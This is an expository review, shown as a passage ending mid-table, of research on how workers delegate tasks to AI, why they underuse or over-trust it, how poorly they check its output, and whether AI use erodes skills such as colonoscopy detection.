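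The results for documents fit the researchers' explanation less well. People writing alone can change how they work without anyone's agreement, yet single-author documents took as long as before, while documents with several authors took less time. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people felt more comfortable using Copilot to keep up with their colleagues' edits than to draft text. If so, people's views of what AI does well mattered too. The estimate for single-author documents is also very imprecise, compatible with anything from a 19% speedup to a 20% slowdown for regular users.

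Dislike could also explain why email changed most, since many people would be glad to do less of it. Plenty of people dislike meetings too, but they may not be able to shorten them. The trial measured neither how workers felt about each activity nor how often Copilot made mistakes, so it can't separate the effect of dislike from that of reliability. Asking workers beforehand how much they disliked email would have helped.

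More of people's colleagues now use AI. About half of American workers reported using it in January 2026, according to MIT's *Humans in the Loop* (2026), a study of how more than twenty companies tried generative AI. Teams in which everyone has an AI assistant may find it easier to agree on shorter meetings, but the Copilot trial provides only weak evidence on this. Workers with more Copilot users among their close colleagues changed their habits about as much as others did, but they typically had only two such colleagues.

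Employers also had a large influence on how much people used Copilot. At the firm with the lowest use, workers with licences used it in 6% of weeks on average, compared with 75% at the firm with the highest. The employer alone explained 26% of the variation in use, while the amount of email, meeting and document work people did before the trial explained 12%. Dillon and colleagues suspect differences in training or management, which they couldn't observe. A worker who doesn't use Copilot may consider it unreliable, enjoy writing her own emails, or work at a firm where nobody has shown her what it can do.

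## Why workers keep tasks that AI would do better

Some workers in the Copilot trial may have left it unused because they worried about how using it would look. That worry could lead someone to keep work that the AI would do better, regardless of whether they dislike the task or doubt the AI. To test this for *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work.

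### When an evaluator can see

Each freelancer labelled 50 blurred photographs, choosing from 16 categories such as "bear" and "oven". After each choice they saw an AI model's answer, and if it differed from theirs, they could keep their own or switch. Switching is a small act of delegation, since the AI's answer becomes the final one for that image. Almog told everyone that the AI was right 85% of the time.

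The job paid $10. About 30% of workers would be chosen for a second job paying $20, based partly on a score from a human-resources specialist. For a random third of the workers, the specialist saw only how accurate their final answers were. For the rest, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

| | Reliance hidden | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which workers switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
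| Share of disagreements in which they switched | 64% | 56% |
| First answers correct | 55% | 56% |
| **Final answers correct** | **79.1%** | **76.4%** |
| Workers whose final accuracy beat the AI's | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Switching and final accuracy both fell, and both drops were clearly significant. Workers whose reliance was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but they didn't become detectably more accurate or better at spotting the AI's mistakes. When Almog simulated cancelling 14% of the other group's switches at random, that group's accuracy gain from AI fell from 23.8 points to 20.4, almost exactly the visible group's gain of 20.3. Someone who wants to look less dependent on AI would do best to overrule it when she is surest of her own answer, but these workers did about as well as if they had chosen at random when to overrule it.

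Workers underused the AI even when their reliance on it was hidden. No worker's first answers were as accurate as the AI's, so all of them could have reached about 85% accuracy by always switching to its answers. Workers whose reliance was hidden fell 5.9 points short of that, and those whose reliance was visible fell 8.6 points short, so visibility explains only part of the gap. People tend to give an AI's information too little weight, which *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* attributes more to overconfidence in their own judgement than to doubts about the AI.

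Almog thinks the experiment understates the effect of reputation, because workers knew the specialist had to score them only on how accurate they would be at the same AI-assisted job. Most employers' criteria are vaguer. But workers may have wondered why the specialist would see their reliance on AI if it didn't matter, and a company that pays people to label images might want their own opinions. Half of the visible group also read that Almog had assured the specialist of their strong track records. The assurance made no difference, and workers often said it raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using AI less.

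### What workers were afraid of

After the job, workers chose whether their public profile would praise them for hard work, skill or confidence in their own judgement. The visible group expected the profile to also show whether they had used AI more than average. Hard work was the most popular choice in both groups, but 25.8% of the visible group chose confidence, compared with 11.9% of the hidden group. Almog concludes that workers fear AI use makes them look unsure of themselves. However, the visible group's instructions also included a reminder that heavy reliance on AI might concern future employers, which could have caused some of the difference.

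People may use AI less when others can see them using it, even if nobody's opinion affects their pay. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) reports an earlier experiment in which 220 people did a similar task for a possible $5 bonus, then joined a short video call to find out whether they had won it. Half knew that the caller would also compare their use of AI with other people's. That half used AI 4.5 percentage points less than the others, and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower. Minority participants reacted more strongly than white participants, but no such difference appeared in the Upwork experiment.

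### Whether AI users pay a price

Almog also had 93 of the rehired workers score other workers' profiles. They could earn more by giving high scores to people who then did well at the same AI-assisted task. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a score by about 1 point, while each extra percentage point of reliance on AI lowered it by 0.36 points. So the workers' fear had some basis, at least if HR specialists judge profiles as these workers did.

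Even so, the visible group seems to have overreacted to the audience. By those weights, using AI 4.3 points less would have raised its scores by about 1.5 points, but the lost accuracy would have lowered them by 2.7.

Managers may impose a larger penalty. In six studies published in *The Leadership Quarterly* in 2026, Samuel Meyers, Yochanan Bigman and Roman Briker examined how supervisors treat people who use AI. *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first study. Pilot participants each wrote a social media post and reported how many minutes it took. The researchers then told 392 experienced managers whether detection software had classified a post as the worker's own, AI-generated or plagiarised. Without seeing the post, the managers had to decide whether to rely on the worker's reported time or pay to verify it.

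In the researchers' statistical model, managers had a 68% chance of relying on the report when the worker had written the post alone, 24% when AI had generated it, and 11% when the worker had plagiarized it.

These percentages measure how often managers accepted a claim about working time, which is narrower than trusting an employee in general. A manager earned $1.50 for relying on an honest report, nothing for relying on an exaggerated one, and $1.00 for verifying. On average, relying therefore paid more than verifying if the report had more than a two-in-three chance of being honest. Managers who cared only about money and were close to that threshold could switch after a modest change of opinion. If managers' estimates of honesty followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, a fall in the average estimate from 74% to 56% would be enough to reduce the share who relied from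 68% to 24%.

The managers may also have had good reason to be suspicious. Someone who generates a post in a minute has more room to exaggerate the time it took than someone who spent twenty minutes writing it. The managers learned about the AI use from detection software, and might have been kinder to a worker who told them about it.

Other results suggest that the penalty extends beyond timekeeping. Managers also trusted AI users less on standard survey measures, even after the researchers accounted for how competent and professional the managers thought the workers were. Blizovsky (2026), writing in Hebrew for the science site Hayadan, reports that five of the six studies were games with real money and the sixth was a field study of academic supervisors assessing their graduate students' actual work. People may also pay AI users less, according to *The AI Penalization Effect* by Kim, Schweitzer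 and colleagues.

### What employers can change

Managers who used AI themselves still trusted AI users less, and the importance of the task made no difference. Permission to use AI was not enough to remove the penalty, according to Blizovsky. Only a policy that explicitly encouraged AI shrank it until it was no longer statistically significant, though some penalty may have remained. (Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, writes that it persists even where employers encourage AI, which contradicts both other accounts.)

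Almog describes a study of child protection workers who used an AI tool to help decide which reported families to investigate. Their managers encouraged them to consult it in team meetings and trained them to recognize what information they had that the tool lacked. Unlike many professionals given AI recommendations, they made better decisions with it. The training may have mattered more than the encouragement, but using the tool openly in meetings at least removes the suspicion that someone is hiding their use of it.

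### Algorithm aversion and the threat of loss

Unlike concern for reputation, algorithm aversion could explain why someone avoids AI when nobody is watching. The term, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced in 2015, originally meant rejecting a system after seeing it make mistakes, even though it performs better than the human alternative. *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?* (Bizer, Filiz and colleagues, 2024) summarises the main findings of the 2015 paper: people lost money by abandoning the better algorithm, and they forgave a human's errors more readily than an algorithm's. *UB study finds framing can boost employee confidence in AI* (Manne, 2025) describes University at Buffalo research in which users tended to forgive small errors, but a major one destroyed their trust however competent the AI had sounded beforehand.

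Researchers now often use the term "algorithm aversion" for any preference for a human over a better algorithm. That preference is far from universal. According to MIT Sloan (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies found that people's choice depends on how capable they think the AI is and whether the decision seems to need personal treatment.

Bockstedt and Buckman (2025), in *Humans' Use of AI Assistance*, tested whether the threat of losing money would weaken people's preference for delegating to a human over an AI. Some participants earned money for doing a task well, while others started with a sum and lost some of it for doing badly. Those who stood to gain strongly preferred the human assistant, even when the AI had outperformed the human, but those who stood to lose delegated to both at similar rates. This held for simple and complex tasks and for different amounts of money. The researchers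 attribute the effect to greater awareness of the situation.

The gap between how often people delegate to a human and to an AI can close without people delegating more to AI. Suppose people facing a gain delegated to the human 70% of the time and to the AI 40% of the time. The gap would disappear if both rates became 55%, but also if the human rate fell to 40% and the AI rate stayed the same. Equal rates aren't ideal either, since people should prefer the AI when it does the task better.

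Bizer and colleagues found the opposite effect. They had 200 German students earn money on a tedious coding task and then choose whether an algorithm with a 70% chance of success or a human expert with a 60% chance would make an investment decision for them. Half of the students began with €5 and would lose €3 if the decision failed. The rest began with €2 and would gain €3 if it succeeded. The possible final sums were therefore the same, and choosing the expert cost 30 cents on average in both groups. Of the students facing a loss, 77% chose the algorithm, compared with 91% of those facing a gain (p = 0.007).

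The researchers had predicted the opposite. They suggest that a loss feels more serious than an equal gain, and that people turn to humans when a decision seems serious. They had already found that people turned to humans when the stakes were raised for an imaginary company.

The two experiments began from very different levels of aversion. Almost all the German students facing a gain already chose the algorithm, so the threat of loss could remove little aversion. They were also shown both success rates, so they had little more to learn by paying closer attention. In *Humans' Use of AI Assistance*, people who could gain money mostly favored the weaker assistant, so paying closer attention could correct more of their choices. This explanation is untested, and an employer who stresses what workers could lose by not using AI might discourage them from using it as easily as encourage them.

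People may also keep a task because they want control over it. Schaap found that people's willingness to give up control for a better outcome depended heavily on context. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played bargaining games with an AI that could advise them, coach them or act on their behalf, and the arrangement they preferred did not perform best.

### Both errors in one worker

Workers' fear for their reputations affects what they delegate only if someone might find out that they used AI. The Upwork freelancers couldn't hide their switches, but an office worker often can, and Almog cites a university survey in which people under-reported their use of AI. This fear should therefore discourage delegation most on work that others examine closely and associate with the person who did it. Workers risk less by delegating dull work that nobody looks at, and they are glad to be rid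 of that work.

The accountant from the first section could easily make both mistakes. Suppose she neither likes nor dislikes writing the commentary, but her boss reads it and she thinks getting caught using AI would cost her $30 in future pay. She keeps the task, even though delegating it would save the firm $20. Nobody looks at how she reconciles the invoices, and avoiding that work is worth $50 to her, so she delegates it, which costs the firm $30. The firm ends up $50 worse off than if she had delegated the commentary and kept the invoices. A survey of how much she uses AI wouldn't reveal the mistakes, because she delegates one task out of two, which is as many as the firm would want.

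This is an inference from separate experiments, none of which measured both dislike and fear for reputation in the same worker across several tasks. It may also be wrong about which tasks are visible, because a client can see an invoice error while a commentary goes unread.

A company could test whether workers keep more tasks when managers can see their AI use. It would record AI use on ordinary work, randomly decide for each task whether the manager sees the record, and tell workers which applies before they start. Workers would rate how much they disliked each task and how much it mattered to their reputation, and independent reviewers would grade AI and human versions of the same work. The sample should include dull tasks that managers watch closely and enjoyable ones that nobody sees, because otherwise the effects of dislike and visibility would be hard to separate.

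If the inference is right, workers should delegate more of the tasks that matter to their reputation when the record is hidden, including tasks they don't enjoy. When the record is shown, they should take back some of the dull work, but they could also keep more of the commentaries that AI would write better.

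## How well people check the work they delegate

An accountant who delegates her invoices to AI because they are tedious still has to decide how carefully to check them. She could spend half an hour checking or skip it, though the first section's decision rule treated the effort of checking as fixed. If people put the least effort into checking the tasks they delegated to save effort, AI's errors will go unnoticed most often on those tasks.

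### A job with no clear end

Checking is work that many people would rather avoid. Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at the Georgia Institute of Technology, explains why in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an article republished by the Kansas Press Association. She compares AI to a very fast intern who delivers good and bad work with the same confidence, gives few clues about where to look for mistakes, and bears no responsibility for the consequences. The worker who delegates gives up control over how the job gets done but still has to answer for it, a problem that David Woods, another cognitive engineer, described in 1985.

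Checking also has no obvious stopping point. Feigh, quoted in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026), points out that people generally know when something they are making is done. Someone checking doesn't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the AI's reconciliation is wrong, and each careful read has a 50% chance of catching an error if there is one. If the accountant keeps finding nothing, the chance of an error falls to about 18% after one read, 10% after two and 5% after three. Each read is as tedious as the last but lowers the risk by less. She can work out when to stop only if she knows how reliable the AI is and how good she is at spotting its mistakes.

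Feigh argues that the time and energy spent on checking often offset AI's gains. The headline of Wilkins's article makes the stronger claim that errors erase "any productivity gains", which doesn't fit the time savings found in several of the workplace trials.

Feigh draws on research into automation and doesn't measure how much effort people hold back. According to Shimabukuro (2026), in an account written with help from Claude, paying people to be right raised the share of wrong AI answers they overruled from 20.0% to 42.3% in one set of experiments. Without the payment, then, people made less effort to check than they could have. Even with it, they accepted most of the wrong answers, so many errors must have got through for other reasons.

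### A hidden error in a data-science task

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) studied how people check a larger piece of work in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*. They watched 20 professionals at a large technology company do a data-science assessment that the company had used in hiring. Five were data scientists, and the rest were designers, product managers and software engineers. The participants had 30 minutes and an AI agent, GitHub Copilot running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the original applicants had several days and no AI.

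The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The instructions stated that the data didn't record who had left, so participants had to construct a stand-in for leaving. The agent tended to construct a circular one. For example, it might label people with long hours and few meetings as leavers, then train a model to predict that label from hours and meetings. The model would predict the label correctly more than 90% of the time, but nobody could use it to learn who leaves.

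The researchers graded each analysis for completeness and validity and asked participants to explain what they had built. The table compares participants who reported more expertise in data science with those who reported less.

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Produced a working analysis with example outputs | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Average validity score | 59% | 50% |
| Average understanding score | 51% | 22% |
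| Models with the circular error | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |

Experts broke the problem into parts, questioned the agent's assumptions and ran out of time more often than non-experts did. One data scientist finished 12.5% of the analysis and understood all the work they had done. Two designers handed in complete analyses but could not explain how their models worked.

Ma and colleagues also rated how much of the decision-making each person kept. People who kept more of it finished less (rank correlation −0.59) but understood more (0.73). Of the 13 people who left model-building to the agent, nine gave the result only a surface review, compared with none of the six who steered the agent through that stage.

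Effort aversion is only one possible reason. One expert who delegated nearly everything said, "I don't verify thousands of lines of code", which sounds like a choice. But a designer who also delegated heavily explained that he didn't know how to do the task. Someone who delegates work because she lacks the skill for it will struggle to check it however hard she tries. Two designers read much of the agent's output, one of them line by line, and both scored only 38% for validity. (People may also lose the skills that checking needs if they stop doing the work themselves.)

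Two other participants had agents check the work, and both finished the whole task without catching the circular error. The agents may have confirmed that every required part was present without checking whether the analysis made sense.

Participants also reviewed another flawed analysis without AI, and 70% noticed that it had wrongly left out people who didn't use the software under study. Nobody noticed that the text discussed what a negative correlation would mean even though the correlations were practically zero. People can therefore fail to check a claim against its evidence even when they haven't delegated anything, and AI gives them many more claims to check.

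### What a sample of 20 can support

The findings on completeness and understanding are fairly strong for such a small study, but the size of the correlations is very uncertain. By a rough calculation, the true correlation between keeping control and understanding the work could be between about 0.4 and 0.9, and the one between keeping control and completeness could be between about −0.8 and −0.2.

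Ma and colleagues also write that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is much weaker. People with a good understanding of their work scored 62% for validity and the others 51%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference between novices and experts in the rate of the circular error could also easily be due to chance, since one fewer faulty model among the novices would have made the two rates equal.

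Only two of the 20 participants, both data scientists, spotted or deliberately avoided the circular error. Eleven others had models that contained it, and none of them noticed, though anyone who had noticed would probably have fixed it. The researchers chose a task that would provoke this mistake, so the result doesn't show how often people miss errors in ordinary work.

Participants also chose how much to delegate. Some may have kept more control because they already understood the problem, rather than gaining that understanding by keeping control. The researchers describe their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test.

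### Why a disliked task may get less checking

A worker might check lightly even if she is skilled, rational and well informed. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who chooses both whether to delegate a task and how hard to check it. If she catches an error, she does the task again herself. Her net gain from checking is

(1 − r)φ(qB − W) − V.

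Here r is the AI's reliability, φ is the chance that her check catches an error, and q is her own chance of doing the task correctly. B is how much better off she is if the task succeeds than if it fails. Doing the task herself takes W in effort, and checking takes V.

W is subtracted from the value of catching an error because a worker who finds one has to do the task she was trying to avoid. In the example that Huang and colleagues use throughout, q is 0.75 and B is 14, so catching an error is worth 9.5 when W is 1 but only 6.5 when W is 4. If W includes dislike as well as time, the accountant has less reason to look for errors in the invoices she hates than in work she doesn't mind redoing.

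In practice, the worker might ask the AI to fix the error, which would weaken this effect. But Huang and colleagues' results barely changed when they made redoing a task 20% cheaper.

### One worker's choice

In the same example, another worker has an effort cost of 1 if she does the task herself, and using the AI has no cost. She gains 8 if the task succeeds and loses 6 if it fails, while her employer gains 14 or loses 12 and bears 30% of her effort cost. She succeeds 75% of the time and the AI succeeds 65% of the time.

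Suppose a worker is bad at spotting the AI's errors, and even her most thorough check would catch only one in six. That check would take 1 unit of effort for an expected gain of about 0.55 units, so she would either do the task herself or delegate it without checking.

| | Does it herself | Delegates without checking |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 75% | 65% |
| Worker's true payoff | 3.5 | 3.1 |
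| Payoff if she thinks the AI is 70% reliable | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| **Employer's payoff** | **7.2** | **4.9** |

The worker does the task herself if she knows the AI's true reliability, but if she thinks the AI is 70% reliable, she delegates the task and the employer's payoff falls by almost a third.

The five-point mistake affects many other workers too. A worker who won't check the AI's work should delegate a task only if doing it herself costs more than 1.4, which is the ten-point gap in success rates multiplied by 14. If she thinks the gap is five points, she will delegate whenever the task costs her more than 0.7. The mistake also makes checking seem less worthwhile, because she expects to find fewer errors.

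Some workers delegate without checking even when they have the facts right, because of the conflict of interest described in the first section. If a task costs a poor checker 1.35, she does it herself and the employer gets 7.1. If it costs her 1.45, she delegates it and the employer gets 4.9.

Small differences in checking ability can also change behaviour abruptly. Suppose doing a task lowers a worker's payoff by 1. If her most thorough check would catch 41% of errors, she does the task herself. If it would catch 42%, she delegates the whole task and checks it with about three quarters of her maximum effort. The jump occurs because her payoff changes linearly with the share she delegates, so her best choice is to delegate all or nothing. If delegating also lowers her payoff by an amount that grows faster as she delegates more, there is a middle range in which she delegates only part of the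 task.

The employer in this example is slightly worse off with the better checker, who delegates even though her checks don't fully make up for the AI's lower success rate. If her checks were better still, the employer would gain from delegation.

Huang and colleagues chose these numbers to make the effects visible, so the numbers don't show how common such workers are. They also applied the model to a real clinician and estimated that the clinician caught 9% of the AI's errors. That estimate rests on a difference of one case out of 38, since the AI alone got 14 right and the clinician using it got 15. The model is more useful for showing which incentives could discourage checking than for predicting how much anyone will check.

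### Better AI and sleepier recruiters

A more reliable AI can make the outcome worse by discouraging effort. If the AI in the example really were 70% reliable, delegating would be the right choice for the poor checker herself. The employer would then get 6.2, still less than the 7.2 it got when she did the task herself because the AI was less reliable.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper, Dell'Acqua tested a similar idea with 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 job applications and judged whether the candidate's mathematical ability was above a threshold. The applications used data from an international survey of adult skills, so the right answers were known. Some recruiters worked alone, while others got recommendations from an AI that was 75%, 85% or 100% accurate. Dell'Acqua told them what accuracy to expect and gave them practice rounds with feedback. The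 recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accurate judgments.

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent less time on each application than those with the 75% AI, and looked at less of the information available. They were also more likely to follow the AI's recommendation and made less accurate decisions. These differences came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

However, the loss of accuracy was small. The blogger Jason Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculated from the paper's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time alone, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. He doubts that the difference between the two AIs would appear in a replication. The measure that combined decisions with confidence only just reached statistical significance, and the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. For example, recruiters read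 that the better AI had made "a few" mistakes and the weaker one "some". Collins thinks the differences in time and effort are more likely to replicate.

His figures also suggest that inattention wasn't the main cause of wrong decisions. Recruiters would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed the better AI. They were right only 74.4% of the time, so they must have overturned far more correct recommendations than wrong ones. More effort would have helped only if it had improved their judgement about when to overrule the AI. The HBS AI Institute looked back on the experiment in 2026 as part of its foundational research, but the experiment is better evidence for a claim about attention than for a claim that firms should buy worse AI.

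### Adding to work that AI has started

People may also put less effort into a task because it no longer feels like theirs. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* reports a 2026 experiment with 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands. Participants all rated the same three slogans encouraging people to drink more water. The researchers told half of them that a marketing professional had written the slogans, and the other half that AI had.

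People who thought AI had written the slogans found the task slightly less meaningful afterwards than the other group did. The difference was 0.07 standard deviations, about enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 47th. They were also 3.4 percentage points less likely to offer a slogan of their own, a relative fall of about 13%, given that about 26% of participants offered one.

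The AI label also made people rate the slogans as less creative and less persuasive. So they don't seem to have held back because they thought the slogans were too good to improve. Some may have felt that their own idea would count for little.

Offering a new slogan is different from looking for errors, and the participants hadn't chosen to delegate anything. Those who declined to add ideas might still have checked the AI's facts carefully. The experiment didn't measure checking, so it shows only that lost motivation is one plausible reason for weak checking.

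### Prompts to stop and think

If people check too little out of habit, software could interrupt them before they accept the AI's work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested such interruptions with 214 people, who reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. Three of the plans contained an error, such as a missing essential step, that carried over into the draft.

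Everyone first gave an opinion of the AI's work. One group then had to pick a step in the plan and say what the AI had assumed. Another had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both prompts, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then judged the work again and wrote feedback on it.

People who considered the AI's assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who answered the what-if prompt accepted it most often. Only these two groups had a statistically significant difference in over-reliance. The trial therefore doesn't show that the assumptions prompt is better than no prompt, though the researchers conclude that it "most effectively reduced overreliance".

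A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, instead linked the assumptions prompt to lower odds of accurate feedback than no prompt (odds ratio 0.45). But it also found that people did better on the tasks with errors, whereas the raw results show they did worse. Both reversals could have arisen if the analysis had accidentally treated inaccurate answers as accurate. Without a correction or a new trial, it's unclear whether the prompt was any better than just clicking "Proceed".

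The prompts didn't measurably increase people's overall mental load. But in separate interviews with 12 people, one called the what-if prompt "more mental work than I expected", and another called the assumptions prompt "more annoying than helpful". Ghosh and colleagues also describe earlier research by Buçinca and others in which the prompts that reduced over-reliance most were often the most frustrating.

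People rated the two prompts together as more helpful than either one alone, but the combination did not significantly reduce over-reliance. A company that chose prompts by asking its staff which they found useful could therefore pick one that doesn't help them catch more errors.

The participants also had more reason to take the prompts seriously than many workers would. Reviewing the AI's output was their whole job for an hour, and good feedback could earn them a bonus. The prompts had no right or wrong answers, so an accountant who wanted to finish her invoices quickly could pick any assumption from the list and move on.

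## Loss of skill after delegation

An accountant who always delegates invoice reconciliation to AI may get worse at it, and then at spotting the AI's mistakes. This loss of a skill through lack of practice is called deskilling. A different risk is that a trainee who has used AI since her first day never acquires the skill.

One measure covers both problems. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, call it the "skilling effect". In simplified form, it is

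λ = average of (Y₁ − Y₀).

Y₁ is how well a worker does a task without AI after using AI on all the earlier ones, and Y₀ is how well she would have done it if she had never used AI. Suppose a trainee starts out reconciling 40% of invoices correctly. Six months of working by hand would raise that to 80%, but after six months with AI she gets only 60% right on her own. λ is therefore 60 − 80 = −20 points, even though she has improved since she started.

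The same person can't both use AI and go without it over the same period, so measuring λ requires a comparison group. Comparing people before and after they start using AI gives λ only if their performance would otherwise have stayed the same. Wang and Baiocchi recommend randomly assigning people to use AI throughout, never use it, or start or stop at different times. They reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic help and found that only 51 examined how people change with continued use.

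### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling is a before-and-after comparison. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marks possible growths on a screen while a doctor examines the patient's bowel with a camera. The main outcome was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds a cancer or at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

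The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. The researchers compared the colonoscopies these doctors did without AI in roughly the three months before their centres introduced it with those they did without AI in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction.

| Colonoscopies without AI | Before AI arrived (795) | After AI arrived (648) |
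|---|---|---|
| **Adenoma detection rate** | **28.4%** | **22.4%** |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Male patients | 38.0% | 45.4% |
| Median age of patients | 62 | 59 |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). This is a difference between two periods, with no comparison group of doctors who went without AI. Once the centres had the AI, they switched it on or off automatically according to the date as part of a randomised trial called ACCEPT, but the fall in detection is not a result of that trial.

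The doctors also didn't choose when to use AI, so the study concerns routine exposure rather than delegation to escape a disliked task. They still examined every patient themselves, and did almost half of their procedures in the second period without AI. People who hand over a task because they hate it may stop doing it entirely, and could lose more skill as a result.

### Other explanations for the fall

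The patients differed between the two periods, as did the technology. Those in the second period were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which has the opposite effect. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age group and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still lower in the second period (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). However, they couldn't adjust for unrecorded differences, and they didn't know why 37% of the patients had been referred.

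Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the second period. This let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), suggests that the extra work may have tired the doctors. But the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, and the doctors were no longer doing screening ones, so their total workload may have risen much less. A change in patients seems the more serious problem, because people from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas.

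The results from days when the AI was on also raise this possibility. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those procedures, down from 28.4% before they had any AI. Randomised trials have generally found that this kind of AI raises detection, so something else probably lowered detection both on days with AI and on days without it. Deskilling could explain this, since a doctor using AI still has to look carefully, but so could a group of patients with fewer adenomas.

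In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary on the study, the gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) points out that the study doesn't report withdrawal times, which measure how long a doctor spends examining the bowel while pulling the camera out. Doctors who hurry find less. If using AI made the doctors hurry even on days without it, shorter withdrawal times would be part of the harm from AI, not a rival explanation for the results. But the doctors would have picked up a bad habit and might still have all their old ability. Osmani likewise doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could truly lose a skill within three months.

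Another objection, that neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly, is weaker than it seems. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, find this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But adenomas per colonoscopy fell by 20%, about the same proportion as the detection rate, and the fall narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). Advanced adenomas are so rare that the study could easily have missed a 20% fall in them.

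The uneven size of the fall is more troubling. The five female doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's rate fell by only 2.9 points, which could be chance. The women did about a quarter of the procedures but account for roughly two thirds of the overall fall. If AI generally eroded doctors' skills, the fall would probably be more widespread, though comparisons between such small groups are unreliable.

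In December 2025, the journal published three letters about the study, including one from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses, and called for trials to test whether the effect is real. They didn't discuss withdrawal times or the mix of patients in their reply, but had acknowledged both problems in the original paper.

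### Follow-up studies of colonoscopy

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since found no clear deskilling. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Each doctor went through the phases in that order, so this comparison wasn't randomised either. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

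| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, so it doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one.

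The two studies also differ in that the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once people stop using AI. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have come to rely on AI, since it hadn't helped them find more growths. The less experienced doctors had an average of about 17 months between the first and last phases, and they may have improved enough through ordinary practice in that time to hide any harm from AI.

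*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a three-year study of 53 doctors that also found no decline. In procedures without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. This study wasn't randomised and has the same problem with the passage of time. Overall, the evidence that AI deskills experienced doctors is weak, but nobody has run the randomised trial that could rule out deskilling.

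### Learning a skill with AI

Researchers can more easily run randomised experiments on people learning something new. In 2026, Shen and Tamkin ran one for Anthropic with programmers learning an unfamiliar library, a package of ready-made code. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI weakened the programmers' grasp of concepts and their ability to read and debug code. Some ways of using it preserved learning, but the programmers chose how to use it, so those who learned well with AI might have learned well without it.

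Wu and colleagues ran their own experiment with logic puzzles that asked people to order six objects using five clues. Each solved puzzle earned one point, worth 15 cents. Participants worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes under one of three randomly assigned conditions, and then alone again. One group had no AI. The other two could click a button to learn the correct position of one object, which cost 0.10 points in one group and 0.18 in the other. The simulated AI was always right, so AI errors can't explain any loss of skill.

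The table shows the results for the 124 people in the analysis.

| | No AI | Expensive AI | Cheap AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average requests for help | None possible | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Improvement from first to last phase, in correctly placed objects per minute | 1.95 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Seconds per puzzle in the last phase | 92 | 87 | 112 |

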